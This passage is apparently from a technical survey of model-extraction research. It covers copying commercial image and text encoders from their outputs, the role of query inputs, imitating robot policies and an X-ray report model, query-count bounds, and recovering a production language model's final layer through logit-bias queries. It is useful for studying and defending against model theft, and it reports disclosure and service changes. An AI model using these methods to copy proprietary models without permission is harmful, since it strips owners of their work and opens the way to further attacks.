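Most of the encoders above were small networks trained on small pictures. Liu and colleagues also copied the image encoder of CLIP, a much larger model. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours. Copying the encoder took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one processor. On four downstream tasks (classifying handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and traffic signs), the copy reached between 93% and 101% of CLIP's accuracy.

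They then copied an image encoder that Clarifai sold as a paid service, without knowing its architecture or training data. With 5,000 queries and $16, they built a surrogate that reached 95% to 102% of the original's accuracy on the same four tasks. Running those tasks through the service cost $931.60, because a customer pays for every training and test image. Copying the encoder was therefore much cheaper than using the service, although this comparison leaves out what Clarifai spent on training.

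Some larger encoders were harder to copy than others. Sha and colleagues applied Cont-Steal to three public ones, using STL10 images, and measured fidelity on CIFAR10. Fidelity was 0.942 for ViT and 0.905 for CLIP's image encoder but only 0.624 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Wu and colleagues used 60,000 images to train a smaller copy of CLIP, which kept about 96% and 97% of CLIP's accuracy on two tasks but only 81% and 83% on two others.

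The tests were also often lenient. In the comparison of five methods above, plain squared error kept 96% of the target's accuracy on handwritten digits but only 45% on the 100-class task, so a good result on digits is weak evidence of a good copy. Some of Liu and colleagues' surrogates were more accurate than their targets. One scored 73.5% on house numbers, where its target scored 57.0%, perhaps because the copier's images resembled house numbers more than the target's training images did. That surrogate may be useful, but it must disagree with the target on at least 16% of the test images.

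Stricter tests of fidelity gave weaker results. Sha and colleagues used a surrogate to design small image changes that would mislead the target. With three techniques, these changes cut the target's accuracy to between 0.13 and 0.20. Changes designed on an unrelated network cut it to between 0.19 and 0.25, so the surrogate helped only a little.

Dziedzic and colleagues measured the distance between the target's vectors and those of several surrogates. After 50,000 queries, the average distance was 14.6 for a surrogate trained with squared error and 40 for one trained with a contrastive loss. An encoder they trained separately, with the same design and data but a different random start, was only 34.1 away. Distance can exaggerate the difference, since a rotated set of vectors is just as useful for training a new classifier. But a surrogate with rotated vectors couldn't be used to search a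 collection that the target had already encoded.

Tamber and colleagues tested this with two commercial text encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They collected vectors for about 8.7 million search queries and web passages and used them to train surrogates, starting from BERT, a public language model released in 2018. The larger surrogate took 268 hours to train on one graphics processor. Each surrogate cost less than $300, including the fees for the vectors.

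They evaluated the copies on BEIR, a collection of search tasks whose subjects differ from those in the training data. The score, nDCG@10, rates the ten highest-ranked results for each search, and 100 is perfect.

| Who encodes what | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original encodes searches and documents | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Surrogate encodes searches, original encodes documents | 51.9 | 47.4 |
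| Surrogate encodes searches and documents | 47.1 | 46.7 |

The Cohere surrogate searched documents encoded by the original almost as well as the original did, so its vectors for searches must closely match Cohere's. When the surrogates had to encode the documents too, they lost about 11% of the score. The loss was larger on some tasks. On FEVER, which tests finding evidence for or against factual claims, the score for Cohere fell from 89.0 to 70.7. On searches similar to the training data, the Cohere surrogate slightly outscored the original, and the OpenAI surrogate came within three points.

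This is the best evidence that a copier can reproduce a commercial encoder from its vectors alone, but it complicates the claim that longer outputs are easier to copy. OpenAI's vectors contain 3,072 numbers and Cohere's 1,024, yet Cohere's model was easier to copy. A smaller surrogate trained on 100,000 Cohere vectors scored 67.5 on searches similar to the training data, while one trained on 400,000 OpenAI vectors scored 64.9. Tamber and colleagues suspect Cohere also started from BERT, because it publishes a BERT-style tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model.

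They also found that the contrastive loss from Cont-Steal worked worse than cosine similarity on text. With 100,000 training examples, the average score was 52.1 for cosine similarity, 47.1 for the contrastive loss with τ = 0.05 and 21.2 with τ = 0.01. They hadn't tuned τ carefully, so a better value might narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that many passages in the training data are alike, so pushing their vectors apart hurts performance.

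A copier might not need the commercial models. Tamber and colleagues cite an independently trained encoder, also built on BERT, that scored 55.1 on a similar set of search tasks, compared with the 55.4 reported by OpenAI and the 55.0 reported by Cohere. Someone who only wants good search results could train a model like that. Copying makes more sense for someone who needs vectors compatible with an existing collection or wants to plan an attack on the original.

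Later research on copying encoders has also turned to protected services, as in *BESA* (2025), which concerns targets whose owners deliberately disturb the vectors.

Labels alone can be enough to copy a model when the copy and the original start from the same public model. Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, copied image classifiers that returned only the top label, with a budget of 5,000 queries. They built their copies from ViT-L/16, a large public vision model, and trained only the final layer. Fidelity reached 94.3% when the owner had built a CIFAR10 classifier from the same model in the same way, but 73.2% when the owner had started from ResNet-18, a smaller public network. With the shared start, the copy already had the owner's encoder, so only the final layer had to be learned from the labels. However, the same shared start gave fidelity of only 60.5% on 67 kinds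 of indoor scene and 62.9% on 256 kinds of object.

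## The case that inputs, not outputs, set the cost

The encoder experiments mostly took the copier's images and text from existing research datasets, so their cost estimates cover queries and computing time but not the work of finding suitable inputs. Shafran and colleagues argue that finding inputs can be the main expense, and that published attacks look cheap because they often give the copier inputs similar to the target's training data.

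The assumption is common but far from universal. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 44 papers on copying image classifiers according to the data the copier used. A third used images from the same source as the target's training set, and 18% used images of the same subjects from another source. Unrelated images were used in 49% and artificial ones in 27%. The shares total more than 100% because some papers tried several kinds.

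### What good inputs are worth

Shafran and colleagues copied a CIFAR10 image classifier that was 95.5% accurate and a language model that was 83.6% accurate on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker had a random share of the target's training inputs, without the labels, and could see the target's full output probabilities. With 10% of the inputs, the copies reached 79.2% accuracy on images and 77.9% on sentences. With half of them, they reached 92.1% and 81.9%.

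In another test, the copier could send as many queries as there were images in the training set, and used unrelated pictures to reach that number. The table shows the CIFAR10 surrogates' percentage accuracy.

| Copier's inputs | Labels only | Full probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% of training images, plus random noise | 26.4 | 47.2 |
| 1% of training images, plus house numbers | 68.1 | 75.3 |
| 10% of training images, plus random noise | 81.3 | 82.6 |

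For a copier who saw only labels, replacing the noise with images of house numbers raised accuracy by 42 points. Replacing labels with probabilities added at most 21 points, and only about one point when the copier had 10% of the training images. This is good evidence that inputs matter more than outputs for classifiers. It also fits what Sha and colleagues found, that embeddings had the largest advantage over labels when the copier's images were unrelated to the target's.

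When the copier used only real training images, it made almost no difference whether the surrogate learned from the target's probabilities, the target's labels or the dataset's correct labels. The target's answers didn't speed up training either. Shafran and colleagues concluded that the target had become a "labeling oracle", which saves the copier the cost of annotation but offers little that paid annotators couldn't. They tested only classifiers, and the conclusion doesn't apply to encoders, because no annotator can write down the 512 numbers that a particular encoder would return for a photograph.

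The argument about cost is weaker. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling CIFAR10's 60,000 images through Amazon would cost $2,400, or four cents each. DFME, an attack that generates its own images, needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. A copier who needed only 3,000 real images could pay up to 80 cents per label without exceeding $2,400.

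At $1 per 1,000 queries, the price Sha and colleagues assumed, DFME would be a bad bargain, costing $20,000 compared with $3 for the 3,000 labels. But querying the target would also cost a fortieth of Amazon's price per label, so a copier with good inputs would have little reason to hire people to label images. The 3,000 images are also only 5% of the dataset, and even with 10% of the training images, the surrogate was 16 points behind its target.

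The calculation also counts the images as free, because anyone can download pictures of trucks and frogs. Gathering inputs therefore isn't the main expense for CIFAR10. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a likely exception, since both the data and expert labels are expensive.

### Why unrelated inputs work at all

Shafran and colleagues use a classifier that divides a plane along the line y = αx to explain why unrelated inputs succeed. Suppose customers only send points with x between 20 and 80. The copier can work out α from two points anywhere on the boundary, including points outside that range, because the same line continues there. If the boundary bends outside the range, the copier needs at least six points, and with more bends it needs ten. The extra points reveal nothing that matters to customers, but the copier can't skip them unless it knows which range customers use.

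To see how far real attacks depend on this, the researchers added a second component to their targets, which returned a plausible but unrelated answer whenever the target had low confidence in its own. Extra queries then helped less, and some surrogates were no better than those of a copier who had sent only its share of the training inputs, or were even worse. The effect was smaller for sentences made of real words.

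This result shows that copiers with unrelated inputs rely on the target behaving consistently across different kinds of input. Ordinary models often do, so the attacks work on them. The modification also lowers accuracy for honest customers. In the set-ups with softened confidence scores, the CIFAR10 target's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% at a mild setting and to 60.4% at a strict one. Shafran and colleagues present the modification as a test of their hypothesis, not as a defence.

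Their estimate of how rarely a random input is useful is less convincing. They count an input as useful if the target is more than 90% confident in its answer, and report that only 0.00001% of random images pass for the CIFAR10 model. But that figure uses probabilities softened with a temperature of T = 2, and without the softening, 59% of random images pass. Because the estimate depends so heavily on this one setting, it is weak evidence of how hard it is to find good inputs.

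### Where copiers can find images and text

Text is the easiest case. Shafran and colleagues got useful answers from the MNLI model by querying it with real words in random order, because these queries share much of their vocabulary with the real sentences. Strings of random letters worked less well. Random pixels were also poor queries because they look nothing like photographs.

Researchers disagree about how easily a copier can find suitable images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) says that data similar to the target's is rarely available online, and presents an attack that needs no real data. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it highly plausible that a copier can gather images of the right subjects. The difficulty probably depends on the subject, since photos of birds are much easier to find than photos of faults in one factory's circuit boards.

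Image generators have made the shortage less serious. Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to make inputs resembling the target's. With no more than 45,000 queries, fewer than the target had training images, they matched earlier attacks that used artificial data and about a hundred times as many queries. This weakens the claim that a copier must choose between real inputs and a huge number of queries. The copier still has to know what to ask the generator for, which is harder when the class names are vague or unhelpful. For such cases, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) describes Stealix, which uses the target's answers to refine the text descriptions.

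Like Shafran and colleagues, Zhuang says that many studies give the copier unrealistically good inputs. Shafran and colleagues infer that the literature exaggerates the threat, while Zhuang argues that it underestimates how vulnerable models are, because copying can succeed without those inputs.

### Inputs for a controller

A copier who sends images knows that each pixel lies between 0 and 255. A controller may instead take 17 unlabelled numbers, such as joint angles in radians, speeds in metres per second and a height above the floor. A copier who doesn't know the units could send 30 where the target normally receives values near 0.5, and would then learn how the policy behaves in situations that never occur. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem, as did Behzadan and Hsu, because their copiers had a working environment that supplied realistic states.

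*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) considers an attacker with no access to the environment. The attacker can send any state to the target policy and see the exact action, but doesn't know the reward, what the inputs mean or what range they cover. While training the surrogate, it has to learn the target's state distribution, which is how often each state occurs when the policy is in use.

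The method starts with a guess at the distribution of states the target encounters, queries the target on states from that guess, and trains a surrogate on the answers by behaviour cloning. Zhuang and colleagues reasoned that a policy behaves in more complicated ways in the situations it was trained for than elsewhere, so states where the surrogate matches the target poorly are more likely to be ones the target encounters. The method shifts its guess towards those states and repeats the process, then trains a new surrogate on its best guess.

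To test the reasoning, the researchers made 600 guesses of varying quality for each of three simulated robots and measured the surrogate's error on each. They scored each guess by its KL divergence from the true distribution, which is zero for a perfect match. If a guess has the right spread for a sensor but its centre is off by z standard deviations, the divergence is z²/2, so an error of three standard deviations gives 4.5. The surrogate's error tended to be larger when the guess was better, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

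### Results on six simulated tasks

In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the surrogate earned 97% of the target's return after 5 million queries. The best rival method, which sent random states from a fixed distribution, reached 70% with the same number of queries and soon fell below 25% as queries increased. After 50 million queries, the surrogate earned 101% of the target's return in the two-legged Walker2D but 47% in HalfCheetah.

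Those are the paper's headline results. Its appendix reports averages over five runs: 97% for Walker2D and 64% for HalfCheetah. The table shows these averages and the size of each state and action, including for three tasks with a simulated Panda robot arm. Independent contributors had published the arm's policies online.

| Task | Numbers in state | Numbers in action | Divergence at start | Divergence after 50M queries | Return ratio after 10M | Return ratio after 50M |
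|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 96% | 97% |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 97% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 19.6 | 4.7 | 40% | 64% |
| PandaReach | 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 100% | 100% |
| PandaPickAndPlace | 25 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 70% | 41% |
| PandaSlide | 24 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3% | 21% |

Walker2D and HalfCheetah have the same state size and the same action size, so output size can't explain the gap between them, but the quality of the starting guess might. HalfCheetah's starting guess was much further from the truth, and after 50 million queries it was still worse than Walker2D's had been at the start. It also began far outside the range in which Zhuang and colleagues had tested their reasoning, which covered divergences up to about 8. However, the two robots also differ in other ways, including how they move and what earns reward.

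Zhuang and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping each target the same and changing only the inputs. They trained each surrogate on a million answers to queries drawn from distributions they had deliberately shifted or stretched. Small errors in the spread of the states did less damage than errors in their centre. Ordinary behaviour cloning copied the policies successfully when the queries came from a simple approximation of the true distribution. That approximation ignored the strong correlations between sensors, so the copier needs only a rough idea of the right inputs.

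The robot arm tasks PandaReach and PandaSlide both have three-number actions, which is further evidence against output size as the explanation. But PandaSlide had the best final guess of the three arm tasks and by far the worst surrogate. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this is because the arm mainly acts at the start, when it sends an object sliding, and then waits for the object to reach the goal, so the surrogate mostly learns how to behave while waiting, which hardly affects the result. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the copier needs to know which states matter as well as how often each one occurs.

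Some of the variation comes from training. For PandaPickAndPlace, the return ratio fell from 70% to 41% between 10 and 50 million queries, although the quality of the guess stayed the same. When the researchers set aside 3 million queries instead of 1 million for training the final surrogate, the ratio rose from 73% to 80% over the same range. Returns were also less consistent when the surrogate had a different number of layers or neurons from the target. The researchers attribute this to compounding error, in which small action errors grow as each one leads the policy into less familiar states.

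The arm tasks were also a mild test of whether a copier can manage without knowing the input ranges. The default starting guess was already close to the truth, so Zhuang and colleagues moved its centre three standard deviations away, but they kept the correct spread for every sensor, which a real outsider wouldn't know.

In the three locomotion tasks, the attack took less than two hours on one graphics processor, while training the target policies had taken between 12 hours and two days. Queries are a bigger obstacle than computing. At 50 commands a second, 5 million queries amount to about 28 hours of continuous control, and the copier must be able to feed the policy invented sensor readings, which someone who buys a robot and watches it move can't do.

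### Random actions for impossible states

Zhuang and colleagues also proposed a countermeasure that uses the owner's better knowledge of the inputs. The policy answers normally when every sensor reading is within its valid range and returns a random action otherwise. They argue that refusing to answer would be worse, because each refusal would help the copier find the edges of the range.

After 50 million queries, the countermeasure had cut the return ratio from 98% to 0% for Hopper, from 101% to 7% for Walker2D and from 47% to 4% for HalfCheetah. The copier's estimate of the state distribution ended 6% to 9% further from the truth than it started, whereas without the countermeasure it ended 75% to 83% closer. The owner didn't hide or blur any answer to a valid query, so these results strongly support the view that inputs set the cost for this kind of copier.

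The defence assumes that the owner knows the valid range. The experiments used the lowest and highest values that occurred during training as its limits. A physical robot may leave this range, for instance if someone pushes it harder than it was ever pushed in training, and a random action could then make a fall or collision more likely. Zhuang and colleagues say that the defence doesn't affect valid queries, but this is true only if the range covers everything the robot will meet.

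A copier could also notice that the policy gives different answers to the same query. To prevent this, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the owner treat each out-of-range state as a point within the range, so that the answers vary no more than usual. Neither version of the defense would stop a copier who already knows the range or has recordings from the robot's normal use.

### Copying an X-ray model without X-rays

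Medical images pose a different problem, because the attacker knows the range of pixel values but may have no medical images to query the model with. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to copy CheXagent, which writes the findings section of a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. They started with 500 everyday photographs from CIFAR-100 and used 1,500 queries in all.

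Earlier researchers had copied a medical image classifier using everyday photographs. A classifier assigns one of its labels to any picture, and Shen and colleagues argue that each label is of some use to the copier. Given everyday photographs, however, CheXagent produced simple, repetitive reports that rarely mentioned disease. Its output space is enormous, but the wrong inputs reveal only a small, uninformative part of it, so in this case a more complex output makes the choice of inputs more important.

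Their method, ADA-STEAL, uses a general-purpose language model to write varied descriptions of chest X-rays, then slightly alters the photographs so that the target produces similarly varied reports. The surrogate was IDEFICS, a general model for images and text, and it trained only on the target's own reports. The table gives scores on test images from MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays. ROUGE-L measures shared wording with the reference reports, and RadGraph compares the medical findings and the relations between them.

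| Model | ROUGE-L | RadGraph |
|---|---:|---:|
| CheXagent (target) | 26.5 | 20.7 |
| IDEFICS before copying | 14.6 | 0.7 |
| IDEFICS after copying with unaltered photographs | 20.2 | 12.5 |
| IDEFICS after copying with ADA-STEAL | 23.2 | 15.6 |

ADA-STEAL reached 88% of the target's score for wording but only 75% for medical content. A second surrogate reached 90% for medical content. However, it was a version of CheXagent itself with the medical language component replaced by a general one, so it probably kept an image component already trained on X-rays.

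These scores compare the surrogate's answers with reference reports, not with CheXagent's answers, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity. They can also make a copy look better than it is when the target is weak. With Med-Flamingo as the target, the surrogate reached 134% of the target's ROUGE-L score, but it was already at 114% before it learned anything from the target. Its RadGraph score was only 44% of the target's.

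Shen and colleagues also varied the starting images, using weaker alterations. Random noise had a RadGraph score of 0.0 and everyday photographs scored 14.1. Real X-rays from the target's own training data scored only 7.9, although the researchers had expected them to show the best result a copier could achieve. They attribute the low score to the alterations making the X-rays less like real ones. They report no result for unaltered X-rays, so the experiment can't show how much worse a copier does without real X-rays.

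## How the size of the output changes the number of queries

Even a copier with ideal inputs needs a minimum number of queries. A larger output can raise that minimum because there is usually more to learn, as a model with 100 outputs has more parameters than a similar model with ten. It can also lower the minimum by putting more information into each answer. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the output the copier sees, and a model simple enough to solve by hand illustrates this.

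### A model with 512 inputs

A linear model with 512 inputs and k outputs computes each output as zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ is a list of 512 weights and bⱼ is a constant. Each output therefore has 513 parameters.

If the model returns exact scores, the copier can start by sending an input of all zeros, and the answer is the k constants. It then sends a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. Subtracting the constants from the answer leaves the first weight of every output. After doing the same for the other 511 positions, the copier knows the whole model from 513 queries. The total is 513 whether k is 1 or 10,000, because each extra output adds 513 unknown parameters but also adds one number to each of the 513 answers.

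Now suppose the model returns only the label with the highest score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the label, so the copier only has to learn how k − 1 of the outputs differ from the remaining one. That leaves (k − 1) × 513 parameters. At 16 bits each, they contain (k − 1) × 513 × 16 bits, while an answer that is one of k labels carries at most log₂ k bits. The copier therefore needs at least

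(k − 1) × 513 × 16 / log₂ k

queries. For k = 10, this is 73,872 / 3.32, or about 22,000. For k = 100, it is 812,592 / 6.64, or about 122,000.

| Labels (k) | Bits to learn | Most bits per label | Fewest queries with labels only | Queries with exact scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 8,208 | 1.00 | 8,200 | 513 |
| 10 | 73,872 | 3.32 | 22,000 | 513 |
| 100 | 812,592 | 6.64 | 122,000 | 513 |
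| 1,000 | 8,199,792 | 9.97 | 823,000 | 513 |

Going from 10 labels to 100 multiplies the information to learn by 11 but only doubles the information that a label can carry. A larger output therefore takes more queries to copy when the copier sees only labels, much like a game-playing policy that reveals only which button it pressed. The number of queries stays the same when the copier sees every score, which is similar to an arm controller that returns seven exact joint commands.

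The bound assumes that all combinations of 16-bit values are equally likely, that each gives a different classifier, and that the copier wants to identify the right one exactly. It also assumes that every answer is as informative as possible, which requires all k labels to be equally likely given what the copier already knows. Real answers are usually more predictable, so the copier may need more queries than the bound suggests.

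An approximate copy can take far fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a deep CIFAR10 classifier with 88.8% fidelity using 250 queries. They had all the training images without labels, and their method also learned from images they never sent to the target. Ordinary training on the target's answers to 4,000 queries reached 87.4% fidelity.

### Two theorems

Learning theory generalizes the result for labels using the Natarajan dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that meets the following condition. Each input can be given two different labels so that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each input, some model in the class outputs the chosen labels. If a learner receives random inputs labeled correctly by some model in the class, the number of examples it needs to bring its error rate below ε with a given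 confidence is at least proportional to d/ε, and exceeds that by at most logarithmic factors. For the linear model above, d is roughly 500 per label, so the number of examples grows almost in proportion to k.

For vector outputs, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves a theorem about a table of a language model's logits, with a row for each possible opening text and columns for the possible continuations. The model has logit rank d if d of the columns are enough to rebuild the others as weighted sums. Under the theorem, if the table is close to rank d, an algorithm that can query logits will learn a good approximation of the model. The time and number of queries grow polynomially in d, the vocabulary size and the text length.

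Without queries, the same task is probably infeasible even at d = 2, because models that simple can encode the noisy parity problem. In that problem, a learner must work out which bits of a string determine an answer when some of the answers are wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it. The theorem doesn't give a practical query count for a commercial model, but it shows that query access can matter more than the size of the output.

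### Why real networks depart from the example

In the linear model, the same equations hold for every input. A neural network contains units that respond only to some inputs, so an equation that holds for one input may fail for another. The copier therefore needs additional queries to find where each unit switches on or off, and the number of parameters doesn't account for them.

Exact scores are also an idealisation, because real services round their answers to 32 or 16 bits. With unlimited precision, the copier could recover all the linear model's 16-bit parameters with a single query. If the parameters are whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 and the inputs are successive powers of 2¹⁶, the binary digits of each score are that output's 513 parameters written one after another.

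Rounding also damages methods that compare nearly equal answers. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered feed-forward blocks, a standard component of language models, from the public models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They separated the blocks from the models, so they could send inputs directly to each block and see its full output. Their method estimates the curvature of the output by making small changes to the input, and rounding can erase the small differences in output. They tested this on part of a Qwen block by rounding only the returned numbers.

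| Format of the returned numbers | Typical error of the copy |
|---|---:|
| 64-bit | 0.08% |
| 32-bit | 0.8% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1.9% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8.0% |

FP16 and BF16 numbers are the same length, but BF16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision. The error was four times as large with BF16, even though Shi and Fu had loosened the attack's acceptance threshold for it. The number of bits in an answer is therefore a poor guide to how useful the answer is to an attacker.

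A wide output can still greatly reduce the number of queries. To recover a block with m hidden units, Shi and Fu must measure curvature at enough points that the number of points times the number of outputs is at least 2m. This condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee recovery. Their Qwen block has 3,072 hidden units, so they need at least 48 points with 128 outputs and would need at least 6,144 with a single output. Each point takes 147,456 queries regardless of the number of outputs, so the minimum would rise from about 7 million queries to about 900 million.

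The saving depends on the numbers in each output being different enough from one another. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 1,000 classes, once using all its probabilities and once using only the five highest. After about 130,000 queries, fidelity on the top five labels was 86.4% with all the probabilities and 86.7% with five. After 1.3 million queries, it was 96.2% and 95.9%, so the other 995 probabilities still made almost no difference. Long outputs from a robot are probably redundant in a similar way, since each position in a planned movement is close to the one before. Redundancy may also help explain why OpenAI's text encoder was no easier to copy than Cohere's, even though its embeddings are three times as long.

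### The final layer of a language model

Language models provide the best-studied example of correlated outputs. At each step, a model computes one logit for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the smallest computes its 32,000 logits by multiplying a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers by a fixed matrix W.

In a toy version with three tokens and a hidden vector of one number, g, W might be (2, 1, −1). The logits are then 2g, g and −g, so a copier who sees that the first is 4 knows that the others are 2 and −2. Similarly, each logit vector from the LLaMA model has 32,000 numbers, but only 4,096 of them can vary freely, so once someone has 4,096 independent logit vectors, every later one is a weighted sum of those.

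*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this fact at about the same time to learn about commercial models. Both methods stack the logit vectors from many prompts in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction. With perfect precision, the number of non-zero singular values would equal the length of the hidden vector. Rounding makes the rest very small instead of zero, so the length is the number of values before a sharp drop. For a public model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, Carlini and colleagues' method estimated the length as 2,047.

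The same calculation gives the final layer's matrix, W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, where h is the number of values in the hidden vector. No number of queries can determine the unknown matrix, because changes in the earlier layers can compensate for changes in W and leave every output the same.

Commercial services didn't return whole logit vectors, but some returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. If a bias of 100 puts a token 93 points above the model's usual first choice, the token's true logit must be 7 points below the first choice's. Each query could compare four tokens with the first choice, so recovering one logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries.

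With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older models. Recovering the layer cost $4 for ada, which has a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers, and $12 for babbage, which has one of 2,048. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these sizes but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and didn't attempt it.

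Finlayson and colleagues estimated a hidden size of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, but their evidence was less exact than that. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, and the researchers reasoned that faulty outputs had inflated the count and that hidden sizes are usually powers of two. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is weaker because Carlini and colleagues found a hidden size of 1,536 for babbage-002, another OpenAI model.

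Finlayson and colleagues also showed that redundancy reduces the number of queries needed. Once a copier has enough outputs to describe the space containing all the logit vectors, they can work out a complete new vector with about 800 queries instead of 20,000. That space differs between models, so it can also be used to identify a model.

### The price of seeing only the top token

Carlini and colleagues measured how much more the logits cost when a service returns less, which tests the counting argument on real language models.

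| What the service returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five highest log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Highest log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Top token only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Top token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

All four methods rely on the bias setting. When the service returns only the top token, the copier adjusts the biases until a different token comes out on top, and the bias needed to do this gives the gap between the two logits. Even with the best method, each logit required about 15 times as many queries as when the service returned five log-probabilities, and the result was less precise.

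They also proved that no method can use far fewer queries than the best one they found. Suppose a vocabulary has l tokens, each logit could be anywhere in a range of width B, and the copier wants every logit to within ε. An answer that names one of l tokens carries at most log₂ l bits, so any method needs at least l × log₂(B/ε) / log₂ l queries. If the service lets the copier bias only N tokens at a time, log₂ N replaces log₂ l in the denominator. For B = 100, N = 300 and 18 bits of precision, the minimum is about 3.0 queries per logit, and the best method uses 3.7.

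The proof assumes that the logits are independent, so a copier who already knows the space they lie in can use fewer queries than the bound, as Finlayson and colleagues' shortcut does. But the copier must first collect thousands of complete logit vectors to learn that space.

### What changed after 2024

The results for OpenAI's models predate changes to its service. Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023, according to their blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine biases with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so the attack didn't work on its models.

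Log-probabilities still reveal other details, such as the number format of a model's logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, identified this format from a single query. To turn logits into log-probabilities, a model subtracts the same constant from each one, so a log-probability may have many decimal places even when the logit has only 16 bits. The researchers searched for a constant that, when added back to all 20 log-probabilities, gave numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format.

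Nobody seems to have extended the attack on the final layer to the rest of a commercial model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do so, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. In work from August 2026, Shi and Fu recover blocks from inside a language model, but only when the copier can query the block directly. Without that access, the copier would have to work out the block's responses from the model's final outputs, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

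### Why trained surrogates fall short of exact copies

Most copiers train a surrogate instead of solving for the weights, and more queries don't always make the result exact. Jagielski and colleagues gave a copier the target's own training images. Using the same random starting weights and image order as the target raised fidelity only from 93.4% to 93.7%. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation, which training amplifies. On images altered to mislead the target, fidelity was 67.1% without the same starting weights and order, and 73.6% with them.

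They also cite a theorem about networks with random weights. It covers learning methods that use data only through noisy averages, including the usual ways of training neural networks. The number of examples such a method needs to copy a random network faithfully grows exponentially with the network's depth. Trained networks are more regular than random ones, so the theorem doesn't predict how a surrogate of a commercial model will perform. But it suggests that a copier who wants an exact copy should use individual answers in some way other than through noisy averages.

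Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether a copied network always gives the same answers as the original is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both. In practice, researchers compare answers on a sample of inputs or, if they have the original weights, compare the recovered weights with those.

### Solving for the weights

Exact methods mostly target networks built from ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear between the points where units switch on or off. Jagielski and colleagues searched along a straight line through the input space for bends in the logits. One unit switches at each bend, and the changes in slope around that point reveal the unit's weights up to a scale factor.

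For example, a network with one input might compute 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). Its slope is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 6 when x is above it. From this bend, the copier learns the position 0.5 and the product 3 × 2. The copier doesn't need the separate factors, because 6 × max(0, x − 0.5) is the same function.

The sign is harder to find. A unit that switches off as x increases can produce the same bend as one that switches on, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, which the rest of the network could supply. The copier therefore needs information from elsewhere in the network to determine the sign. If the network has one hidden layer, the copier can then solve for the output layer with ordinary linear algebra.

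Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated model extraction as codebreaking, with the weights as the secret, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They recovered weights about a million times more precisely than earlier work, with a hundredth of the queries. Progress on deeper networks was slow. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), the step that recovers weights up to scale and sign had worked only on networks with three or fewer layers. By 2026, researchers had recovered deeper trained networks from their logits.

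In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) recover weights from networks with units smoother than ReLU, including the GELU and SiLU units common in language models. Their method requires units that behave almost linearly outside a narrow region, according to NTU's 2025 announcement of a talk with the same title.

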